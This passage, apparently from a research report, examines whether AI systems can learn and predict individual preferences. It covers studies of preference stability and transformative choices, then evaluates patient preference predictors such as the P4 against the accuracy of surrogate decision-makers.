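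When Chen and colleagues looked at all the participants together, they found stable differences between them, above all in how much they liked long answers. But six conversations were too few to show how a particular person differed from the rest. In simulations with differences of this size and equally short histories, the correlation for length was only 0.044. Even when the researchers doubled the differences, no feature had a correlation above 0.133.

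Personal information added little to predictions. A model with the same weights for everyone predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher with 65.8% accuracy. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. Adding information about people's demographics and their experience with language models made predictions slightly worse.

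These statistical models used a fixed list of features, and a language model given the whole history might pick up patterns those features miss. But Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up that recruited 530 of the participants again two years later. It found that training language models on an individual's own preferences was only marginally better than training them on everyone's.

Choices between lotteries may be easier to predict because lotteries differ only in amounts and probabilities, and a single number for risk aversion accounts for much of the disagreement between people. Two answers from a chatbot can differ in length, tone, accuracy and many other ways, so each rating gives little information about how much a person cares about any one of these. The singer's options, surgery and radiation, also differ in many ways.

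### Carrying preferences to new tasks

Many tests of prediction use new questions that are much like the old ones. Ellis and Huang designed their second set of lotteries to be similar to the first. Wojtowicz and colleagues drew all their dilemmas from one collection and did not study whether what they learned in one domain carried over to another. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the information in the prompt, so the remaining questions were new to the program, but most participants had probably thought about politics, religion and family long before the interview.

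*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) addresses transfer directly with a system called CLIPR. CLIPR uses a language model to study examples of the requests it will have to handle and ask the user about preferences the examples leave open. It turns the answers into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." If its accuracy later falls unexpectedly, it asks more questions. It accepts a revised rule only if the revision does no worse on earlier decisions.

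On three sets of ambiguous household requests, language models with these rules chose the preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 50%, 28% and 31% with no information about the user. When the models were given examples with the right answers instead of rules, they did as well on the first set, at 83%, but no better than with no information on the third, at 27%. The rules also worked for requests unlike those the system had learned them from, and other language models could use them with little loss of accuracy. Users can read such rules too, which would be useful to a patient who moves to a new hospital.

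A rule can still differ from what the user said. In an excerpt from the 30-person user study, someone asks the system to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the rule is to avoid caffeine after lunch. This is harmless in a kitchen, but a similar error could matter in a rule about when to stop treatment.

More importantly, the new requests still depended on preferences the system had already asked about. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that the examples available in advance cover the relevant considerations, that the user's preferences stay the same, and that the user accepts or rejects each decision after the system carries it out. The first assumption can fail in a new situation, as it did for the woman whose past treatments had never threatened her speech. The third fails for operations, which a patient has to accept or reject beforehand.

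A speed-dating study suggests that people's responses to something really new can be hard to predict. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites the 2017 study, by Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, which found that much of the attraction people felt was specific to the person they had met and could not be predicted from questionnaires they filled in before the dates.

### Small stakes

None of these studies tested a high-stakes decision. Answering the General Social Survey has no consequences for the participant. In the moral dilemmas, people judged what someone might do, and the result did not affect them. A mistake by CLIPR means the wrong drink or a misplaced object. Programs that predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen address far more serious decisions.

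Ellis and Huang raised the stakes slightly in two questions of the second set, one easy and one hard, by multiplying the prizes by about ten. The hard question offered a choice between a gamble that paid either $38.50 or $19 and one that paid either $47 or $8. However, they report accuracy only for broad groups of questions, so the results do not show whether the agents did worse on these two.

Separate results would have been informative, because their expected-utility model makes a strong prediction about larger prizes. Apart from a tiny adjustment, it gives an amount of money *x* the utility

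*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where ρ measures how much the person dislikes risk. Multiplying every prize by ten multiplies every utility by the same number, 10^(1−ρ), so the person's favourite gamble stays the same. For a typical subject, with ρ equal to 0.35, this number is about 4.5. The differences in utility also grow 4.5 times, and since the model assumes softmax choice, it predicts that people will make fewer mistakes. Someone who happily gambles with $4 may well become more cautious with $40, and much more so with their savings. Even so, two questions with a top prize of $47 could reveal only a little about decisions that change a person's life. There was also only a one in 52 chance that a subject's own answer to a given question would determine their bonus.

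The study by Park and colleagues also included choices with real money. Participants played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. The interviews and surveys did not help Claude Opus 5.5 predict these choices. Its average error was 0.29 with both and 0.27 with only demographic facts. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was room for improvement. The model also predicted that people would try harder to maximise their earnings than they did, and giving it more information about them did not correct this.

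The same interviews and surveys clearly improved predictions of what people would say about their attitudes and personalities. Small, one-off games may just be hard to predict, and an interview might be more useful for predicting a decision that a person has good reason to think about carefully. But the games were the only part of the study in which people's choices cost them anything, and the two-hour interviews did not improve predictions of those choices.

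## Do people have preferences about situations they have never met?

When a program predicts someone's choice badly, it may have had too little information about her, or she may not have had a preference. The case for modelling people's values depends on those values existing before the decision, and in a new situation they may not.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have found that people often work out a preference when someone asks for it, instead of reporting one they already had. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a famous demonstration in 1971. They showed students pairs of gambles that were worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safer gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were

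0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 and 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

The students first chose which gamble in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students, 127 contradicted themselves every time they had chosen the safer gamble, by putting a higher price on the riskier one.

Random mistakes would have caused reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was much rarer. A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds, but pay more attention to the odds when choosing between two gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

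A program given only the students' choices would infer that they preferred the safer gamble, while one given only their prices would infer the opposite. The designers could decide that choices express what people value and that prices are distorted, but that is a normative assumption that the data don't support over the reverse. Similarly, the singer with cancer of the larynx might choose surgery when her doctor describes the two treatments side by side, yet say her voice is worth a great many years of life when he asks her for a number.

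But preferences like these are not arbitrary. The gambles were almost equal in value, and nobody would price a chance of winning $4 above the same chance of winning $400. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from more basic values and reasons. If so, a program might predict a preference before the person has formed it, provided the program has an accurate model of those values and reasons and of how the person constructs preferences from them.

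### Experiences that change what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some decisions people lack even the information they would need to construct a preference. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) sets out her argument, whose best-known example is the decision to become a parent. On the standard account of rational choice, a person needs a utility for each outcome. Part of the value of being a parent is what it is like to live as one, and Paul holds that people can learn this only by becoming parents. Someone without children therefore can't work out the expected utility of having a child or use it to decide whether to have one.

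Parenthood may also change his other values. Suppose he loves parties now, and by his present standards life without a child rates 7 and life with one rates 5. By the standards he would have as a father, the same lives rate 4 and 9. He should therefore stay childless by his present standards but have a child by his future ones. Even a program that had all four numbers couldn't determine which standards he should use, because standard decision theory has no rule for weighing present values against future ones.

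Many people would reply that he should ask parents, or let an AI system predict how he would feel, but Villiger objects that such a prediction can't rest on the man's own values about parenthood. A program might detect that he watches a lot of baby videos, but it needs a rule that connects this with enjoying parenthood, and that rule has to come from other people who became parents. It could instead use a rule from his own past, for example that he usually enjoys whatever he has written about warmly, but that rule would be based on experiences other than parenthood.

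This objection to prediction is weaker than it may seem. If most singers who lost their voices were glad afterwards that they had chosen surgery, the patient would want to know, even though these were other people's feelings. Villiger's further point is harder to answer. Even with accurate forecasts, someone has to decide how much the patient's current values should count against the values she would come to have. He notes that major medical decisions are often transformative in this way.

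### When a person's values do not rank the options

Someone may also fully understand both outcomes and still have no preference between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person who can't rank these isn't indifferent. If she were, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to move, and for many people it wouldn't.

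The difference between this and ordinary uncertainty matters for a program. The treatment that would leave the chronically ill woman unable to speak scored 10 − *w*, where *w* is the worth of her speech in months of life. If *w* is 15 and the program lacks that value, a few good questions may be enough to find it. But perhaps she is sure only that her speech is worth between six and twenty-four months, and further thought doesn't narrow the range. The score then runs from 4 down to −14, so her values don't determine whether the treatment is worth having. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using utility functions that give such ranges, so that the system can show the person that the choice is hard.

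Philosophers disagree about what makes such choices hard. Some think the person lacks relevant information, some that words like "better" are vague, and some that the values involved can't be compared. Ruth Chang holds that the options can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. When options are on a par, she argues, people can make one of them better for themselves by committing to it. In Villiger's example, a woman torn between medicine and philosophy might decide to be someone who takes responsibility for the well-being of others, which gives her a reason to choose medicine that she didn't have before.

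An observer can't see any of this in someone's behaviour. Villiger points out that someone who commits to tennis when it is on a par with football will choose tennis again the next time, just as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts into tennis without committing, she may switch to football later, just as if she were indifferent. A program that observes her will record a preference in the first case and a tie in the second. When she chooses a career, it might then advise her to choose medicine because it fits her established preferences, when she could still decide what kind of life she wants. Villiger suggests programming systems to flag a possible hard choice when the options serve different kinds of value and several rankings explain the data equally well. That would be better suited to a system that gives information than to one that makes recommendations.

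### How stable are people's answers?

If people make up their preferences on the spot, they should often give different answers to the same question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

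In one of the harder questions, participants chose between two patients. One was underweight, would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The other was obese, would gain twenty years, had waited three and had no dependents. The patients also differed in how many hours they could work afterwards. Participants were almost evenly divided. Across repeats of the question, each person gave their own more common answer 86.4% of the time on average. Someone with exactly that score would answer differently on two occasions nearly one time in four. The average was above 99% for three easy questions.

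Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause, because people took longer on this question when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds). Their answers were also less stable when the two patients scored nearly the same under the weights that a statistical model had estimated for them. Softmax choice predicts this pattern, so the pattern is compatible with real preferences that are nearly balanced. But it makes preferences harder to learn, because close questions are also the most informative, as they were for finding the border official's threshold.

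Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each single-session model had only about 60 answers to learn from, while the models of different people used all their sessions. When the researchers simulated someone who always followed a fixed rule, single-session models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

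The participants had nothing at stake, and might have thought harder if they had been doctors or patients. Studies of seriously ill people are closer to the high-stakes decisions in this report. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research that asked people more than once which treatments they would want near the end of life. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences were stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies and reached the opposite conclusion. In ten of them, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

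The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her mind at least once, so patients interviewed more often had more chances to be counted as unstable. Suppose that 15% of patients change their answer between one interview and the next, whatever they said before. A study with two interviews would count 15% of patients as unstable, and a study with seven would count 62% (1 − 0.85⁶). Among the better studies in the newer review, the share of patients who changed their minds was indeed about seven percentage points higher for each additional interview.

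Some of these changes are reasonable. A patient who learns that her cancer is incurable may stop wanting aggressive treatment even though her values haven't changed. In three studies in the newer review, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. Hopelessness, depression and distress were also associated with changes in some studies. But broad goals, such as living longer or being comfortable, changed about as often as preferences for particular treatments, which is evidence against the idea that stable values lie beneath changing choices. In a Yale study that NEJM Clinician describes, researchers interviewed 189 older people with advanced illness at least every four months and asked, among other things, whether they would risk disability to avoid death. Some people's answers went back and forth even while their health was stable.

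Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were generally more stable among inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without a serious illness. The groups may differ in other ways, but the finding is consistent with people forming firmer preferences about a situation once they are in it. If they do, a program that learned from someone's healthy years would rely on her less settled views.

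### Extending known values to new outcomes

Even people with firm, stable values have never shown most of them in their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never run away from one, so nobody could learn this preference by observing him. He uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting such attitudes from the few a person has revealed. The problem becomes harder as AI systems become able to bring about more outcomes, including some that nobody has experienced.

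His solution is to infer values from other values. Anyone can guess that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the stranger presumably wants to stay healthy and a scorpion is a threat to that. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes,

where *r*(*o*) is how much the person values *o* for its own sake. The impact on another outcome is the difference that *o* makes to its expected value, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose that Miriam gives having flu a value of −10 and not having it a value of 0, and that she believes a vaccination would reduce her risk from 15% to 5%. If she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is

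(0.05 × −10) − (0.15 × −10) = 1.

An ordinary utility function could also give vaccination a value of 1, but it wouldn't include the reason. If flu died out, a program using that function might keep booking her appointments. A program that included the reason would infer that vaccination no longer had any value to her. This helps in novel situations, including many where nearly everyone shares the underlying value, as with scorpions and large catastrophes.

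The method is less useful when several underlying values could explain the same choices. Suppose the singer has performed for thirty years and turned down better-paid work to do so. She may love making music, having an audience, or the physical act of singing. Every concert gave her all three, so each explanation fits her past equally well. After surgery she could still play the piano in public, which would preserve much of what she values if she loves music or an audience, but not if she loves singing itself. De Font-Reaulx's formula can be used to work out what follows from each explanation, but not which is right. It also requires a figure for *r*(*o*), and if Paul is right, the singer herself can't supply one for a life without a voice.

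### Aiming at what people would conclude after reflection

One reply is that a system should aim at the preference a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think about them, rather than the one she happens to express. This would remove much of the instability that comes from misunderstanding, passing moods and the wording of questions. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should follow actual or better-informed preferences.

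Careful judgements are hard to collect in large numbers, since each may take someone hours. In 2018 Evans and several colleagues studied whether a program could predict them with the help of quick ones. They asked people to judge the truth of political statements and to compare rough estimates of quantities, sometimes within seconds and sometimes after several minutes. A program could then use many quick judgements and fewer slow ones to learn how the two are related. A patient might give her first reaction to thirty descriptions of treatments and think about three of them for an hour. If she became more willing to accept a long hospital stay each time she thought about it, the program could predict the same change in her other answers.

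Researchers can check whether slower judgements about political statements and estimates are better because these have right answers, but there is no right answer against which to check a patient's values. Researchers can test whether a program predicts what she says after an hour, but the aim is to predict what she would say after as much information and reflection as she needs. If the prediction differs from her answer, the program may be wrong, or she may not have thought for long enough. She might also reach different conclusions depending on whether she first talked to a surgeon or to a patient who regretted surgery, in which case there would be no single reflective preference to predict.

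Someone also has to decide what counts as good reflection. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences provide no standard for this, and that methods for screening out distorted preferences rely on standards from elsewhere, such as ideas about human flourishing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling people's mistakes as the result of limited time and mental effort, which gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. This rule is sensible but can fail, because someone who spends weeks worrying about an operation may not be thinking more clearly than she was on the first day.

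Using the reflective target therefore makes it possible to correct mistakes, but leaves no clear test of success. It also makes it easier to override people. If a system fails to persuade a patient, someone can always justify overriding her by claiming that she would agree if she thought about it properly, and she cannot prove otherwise.

### Replacing preferences with values and norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, more radically, that systems stop treating preferences as the basic thing to learn. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. For the singer, the values might include survival, music and not being a burden on her family. The second stage may leave some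 options unranked, so the model doesn't have to assign her a preference where she has none.

This should help with new situations, because a system that has learned why she made her earlier choices can check whether the same reasons still apply. But it is often hard to infer her reasons from her behaviour, so the system would have to learn from what she says as well. It also needs to understand concepts such as dignity or being a burden well, and these may mean different things to different people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) recommends treating values as products of particular social and cultural settings instead of abstract, universal things that people possess. A system that followed this advice could draw fewer conclusions about one patient from data about people elsewhere.

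Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned reward function may be adequate for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people usually know how they weigh quality against cost. For a system that helps someone with many parts of her life over a long period, they would replace the goal of satisfying her preferences with norms that suit the system's role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. They think the people it affects should agree on these norms. Such an assistant could behave well towards a patient who has no settled preference without predicting her choice, for example by explaining both treatments and giving her time.

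This approach gives up a precise target that belongs to the individual. A utility function yields a recommendation and a testable prediction, while people can argue at length about what a good assistant would do. If the norms come from a hospital or a company, they may also suit the institution better than the patient. And for a grave decision, good conduct may not be enough. Once the singer is unconscious, nobody can explain the options to her or wait for her to make up her mind. A widely accepted norm is that whoever must then decide should choose what she would have chosen, which brings back the question of what she preferred.

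## Can a machine say what an incapacitated patient would choose?

The most developed attempt to predict preferences in high-stakes decisions concerns patients who can no longer say what they want. In American intensive care units, at least 70% of deaths follow a decision to withhold or stop life-sustaining treatment, and only about one patient in twenty can make that decision, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. A **surrogate**, most often a relative, usually decides for the others. Researchers have proposed helping surrogates, or even replacing them, with **patient preference predictors**, programs that estimate which treatment the patient would have chosen.

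### Substituted judgement

In many Western countries, the rules for making decisions for an incapacitated patient follow the same order. An advance directive, a record of which treatments the patient would want, comes first. If she left none, her surrogate has to choose what she would have chosen, a standard known as **substituted judgement**. Under this standard, a man deciding whether his comatose wife should have dialysis must ask whether she would have agreed to it, even if he would refuse it himself. If nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes, the surrogate chooses what is best for her.

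*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard's question of what the patient would have decided from its moral claim that her surrogate ought to decide the same way. A predictor can help answer only the question.

Not everyone accepts that a patient's wishes should decide her treatment. According to *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026), a guardian under Islamic law asks what the law requires and what serves the patient's welfare, so an accurate prediction of her wishes would not settle the matter. Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, work in a country where doctors deciding whether to resuscitate a patient don't have to follow her advance care plan and should consider her best interests instead.

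### How often are surrogates right?

In the best-known estimate, surrogates correctly guess which treatments a patient would want about 68% of the time. The estimate comes from a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), which pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same researchers, reports the 68% figure. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

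Some later papers rate surrogates much lower. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance, and Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, wrote that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". If chance means a coin toss between two answers, which would be right only half the time, the review contradicts this.

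The claim makes more sense if the baseline for chance reflects what most patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports answers from 200 patient-surrogate pairs. In one scenario, the patient could have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a program that predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time.

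Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

In this scenario, 97.5% of patients said yes and 97.5% of surrogates predicted yes. If those predictions had been assigned to patients at random, they would have matched the patients' answers 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025, or about 95.1%, of the time. The surrogates' actual predictions matched 96% of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates matched 76.5% of answers, but kappa was never above 0.18, and in one scenario it was −0.02. Surrogates knew what most people want but could hardly tell which patients would answer differently. The pooled figure of 68% can't show whether this was also true in the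 other studies, because it doesn't account for how many patients gave the more common answer.

Surrogates' accuracy varies widely between studies. For scenarios involving dementia and similar conditions, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports agreement from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. It is also unclear whether discussing treatment with the patient improves accuracy. Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates who had done so were no more accurate, and neither were surrogates whom the patient had chosen, but two small studies from the 1990s in the dementia review found that discussion helped. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which the only apparent effect of discussion was to make surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, which is worrying if their guesses were no better.

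### Predictions from what other people want

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a simple rule that used no information about the individual could predict a patient's choice as well as a surrogate could. In polls, most Americans regarded a permanent coma, or any permanent inability to reason, remember or communicate, as no better than death. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other data suggested that many people would accept life-saving treatment that offered even a 1% chance of a condition they found acceptable.

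The resulting "population-based treatment indicator" predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Otherwise it predicts refusal. The researchers applied this rule to suitable scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates. If the rule predicted refusal in a scenario where 80% of patients refused treatment, for example, it scored 80%. Overall, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both scores exceed the surrogates' 68% across the earlier studies, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones the researchers had to leave out.

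On average, therefore, a husband of forty years predicted his wife's choices no better than a rule that used no information about her. But the rule gives every patient in a given scenario the same answer. It will be wrong about every patient who would want to be kept alive in a coma, and a husband may be the only person who knows that his wife would want this.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a way to make such predictions less crude. They wanted to survey a large sample of the population about many medical scenarios, and about their age, gender, education, religion, health, attitudes and relevant experiences. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which preferences.

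Earp and colleagues describe a patient, S, for whom such a predictor might be useful. She is 26, and a cardiac arrest has left her in a persistent vegetative state, dependent on a feeding tube. She made no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about what she would have wanted. If 40 women in the survey resembled her in age and background, and 34 of them would refuse the tube, the predictor might give an 85% chance that S would refuse it too. This estimate could help her family, but it would be the same for any woman with those characteristics, whatever she had said or done.

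### Predictions from the patient's own life

Some philosophers object that this is the wrong kind of evidence, even when the prediction is correct. On a strong version of their view, a decision made for S should depend only on reasons and values she would have taken into account. She might never have thought that being 26, or living in a certain region, was a reason to refuse a feeding tube.

Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. They proposed to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further, on a small collection of text by or about the patient. If S had often written that she would accept any disability to stay with her family, the P4 might predict that she would want the tube, even though most women like her would not.

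The material could include several kinds of evidence:

- behaviour, such as past treatment decisions, purchases and browsing history;
- things the patient wrote for other purposes, such as emails and social media posts;
- her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or her choices in experiments that make her trade one outcome against another;
- what her relatives and friends say about her preferences.

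The designers could give medical records more influence than shopping data by training the model on them more times. They also want the P4 to predict how strong the patient's preferences are and how much she would want her family involved in the decision.

*Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020), an earlier proposal, is closer to the methods described at the start of this report. It describes a hypothetical service, CareDecider, that would learn a utility function for each patient. The service would start from data about other people, then ask the patient further questions, choosing each one to learn as much as possible from the answer. A doctor could later log in and query the estimated utility function. The paper acknowledges that the service might make decisions about situations the patient had never considered.

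### The tests so far

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first proof of concept of a predictor based on machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. One program used demographic facts, a second used information that a hospital record would probably contain, and a third also used richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers tested the programs by cross-validation, training each one on four-fifths of the participants and using it to predict the answers of the remaining fifth, then repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth.

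All three programs predicted the participants' answers better than the participants' partners did, and the best program's average accuracy was 70.6%. The comparison is fair because both predicted the same people's answers to the same question. But even the program with only demographic facts did better than the partners, so the result doesn't show that a program needs to learn about the individual to beat them. It is also hard to judge 70.6% without knowing what share of people wanted resuscitation.

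In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, on an easier task than predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose. They used 50 synthetic patients generated from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. GPT-4 received 28 of each patient's choices and predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy.

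In another experiment, the researchers varied how many choices GPT-4 received. It was right 53% of the time with five choices, hardly better than chance, and 64% of the time with ten. Adding more choices after that helped little. The woman with the chronic illness might have made five such decisions in her life, and few patients will have made ten.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, later tested GPT-4 on choices about which donor kidney to accept. The options differed in how long the kidney would work normally, how long it would work poorly and how long the patient would wait for it. GPT-4 was more accurate than in the cancer study, with less information about each patient. Given one earlier choice by the same synthetic patient, it predicted another with 75.5% accuracy, and given five it reached 80.0%. Choices between kidneys that differ in three ways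 may be easier to predict than choices between cancer treatments that differ in four, but the studies also generated their patients differently.

The 605 kidney patients were simulated with a mixed-logit model, which is softmax choice with different weights for each person. The simulation includes only the random mistakes that softmax assumes, and leaves out those people make because they misheard the doctor, panicked or gave in to a relative. The randomness also limits any predictor's score, because even with a perfect measure of a patient's values, it couldn't predict when she would pick the worse option by mistake.

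The advance-care prototype of Sim and colleagues involved only 15 participants. The project to build a P4 has drawn on this work. Its team reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype on the project website, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. If this figure comes from those 15 people and each counts once, 13 agreed, and one more disagreement would lower the score by almost seven points. Agreement is also a weaker test than prediction if people see the system's answer before giving their own. The study of moral dilemmas and films showed that people can approve of a description of their values even when it predicts their choices no better.

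| Test | Whose choices | What the program used | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues | Patients in earlier surrogate studies | National polls | 78.5% | Surrogates, 78.4% |
| Starke and colleagues | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Survey data | Up to 70.6% | Partners, who did worse |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 50 synthetic patients | 28 choices each | 70.5% | Coin toss, 50% |
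| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | One to five choices each | 75.5% to 80.0% | Coin toss, 50% |
| NUS Medicine | Participants in an early prototype | Answers to scenarios | 86.7% agreement | None |

Ranking these systems by score would be a mistake, because some were tested on easier questions. The indicator from 2007 scored higher than the Swiss programs, but on questions on which most patients agree. On such questions, a system can score well by giving every patient the same answer. In the stroke study, always predicting "yes" scored 97.5%. The results with GPT-4 don't show that it can match surrogates, although Cheng and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable to theirs. Those patients had no families to ask, so there were no surrogate predictions to compare with GPT-4's.

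None of these programs learned from records of what patients had done. The polls, the Swiss survey and the prototype's scenarios all collected stated preferences. GPT-4 received choices, which look more like behaviour, but people made them on a questionnaire and did not have to live with the result. The P4 proposal includes real behaviour, such as past treatment decisions. That part is closest to the goal Evans and colleagues described, but these tests provide no evidence about how well it would work.

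### What counts as a right answer?

In the tests with real people, a prediction counted as correct if it matched what a competent person said she would want in an imagined situation. But people's preferences about treatment can change, so she might want something different once she was ill. A predictor could therefore score 100% on such a test and still be wrong about what an actual patient would want.

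In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain why a better test is hard to design. The patient cannot answer while she is incapacitated. If doctors stop treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her afterwards. If she recovers, she may give a different answer than she would have before, because the illness has changed her. They suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could predict a patient's answer from earlier data only, compare the prediction with what she says shortly before she loses capacity, and ask her again if she recovers. This would be a much more relevant test than a survey of healthy people, although it would cover only patients whose decline was foreseeable or who happened to answer questions just before it.

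Real conditions might also change how surrogates compare with programs. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that relatives in a hospital are under stress and may find the medical facts harder to understand than in a calm interview. If so, 68% overestimates how well surrogates do in practice. Stress doesn't affect a program, but its predictions might also be less accurate in practice, because descriptions of real cases may be confusing or incomplete, whereas study scenarios are short and tidy.

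The tests also reward predicting what a patient would choose, which is not quite the P4's goal. Replying to a critic, Earp and colleagues say that the P4 should find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would in fact have chosen differently. In their example, someone with a morbid fear of needles would have refused intravenous drugs while competent, but that is no reason to withhold them once she is unconscious. The tests would count her refusal as the right answer, so a predictor would score higher by reproducing the phobia than by ignoring it.

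The designers of such a system would have to decide which refusals express a patient's values and which are lapses, and they can't tell this from behaviour. The decision is easy when a patient refuses an injection out of fear of needles, but much harder when a patient refuses chemotherapy after watching her mother suffer through it. Her family could call that experience a trauma that distorted her judgement, or the best information she ever had about what the treatment is like.

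### Is an accurate prediction enough?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 fails whether or not the patient's records contain evidence of what she would want. If they do, her family and doctors would be better off reading it. If they don't, the P4 will still produce an answer, which can only come from patterns in other people's text. That answer looks specific to her, but it rests on the same kind of evidence that the P4 was supposed to replace.

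Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be paralysed for life if she survives. A month earlier, in a long, serious exchange of messages, Alice told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But fine-tuning would discard when she wrote the messages, who she wrote them to and their tone, which help show how seriously she meant them.

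If Alice had never written about illness, religion or death, the P4 might still predict that she wanted to live, as confidently as if she had. Readers could not tell that the answer had little to do with her. Marchegiani notes that current methods for tracing a language model's output to particular training texts do not work well enough to help. The problem would be worse if the answer imitated Alice's way of writing, because her family would recognise her voice even though the answer was a guess.

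Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Suppose Alice's church taught that withdrawing life support is a sin, and she had repeated this for years. Recently she confided to a friend that she was losing her faith, but she still presented herself as a believer to her family. A P4 would probably predict the view that appears in more of her messages. Extra training on personal messages wouldn't help, because they contain both views.

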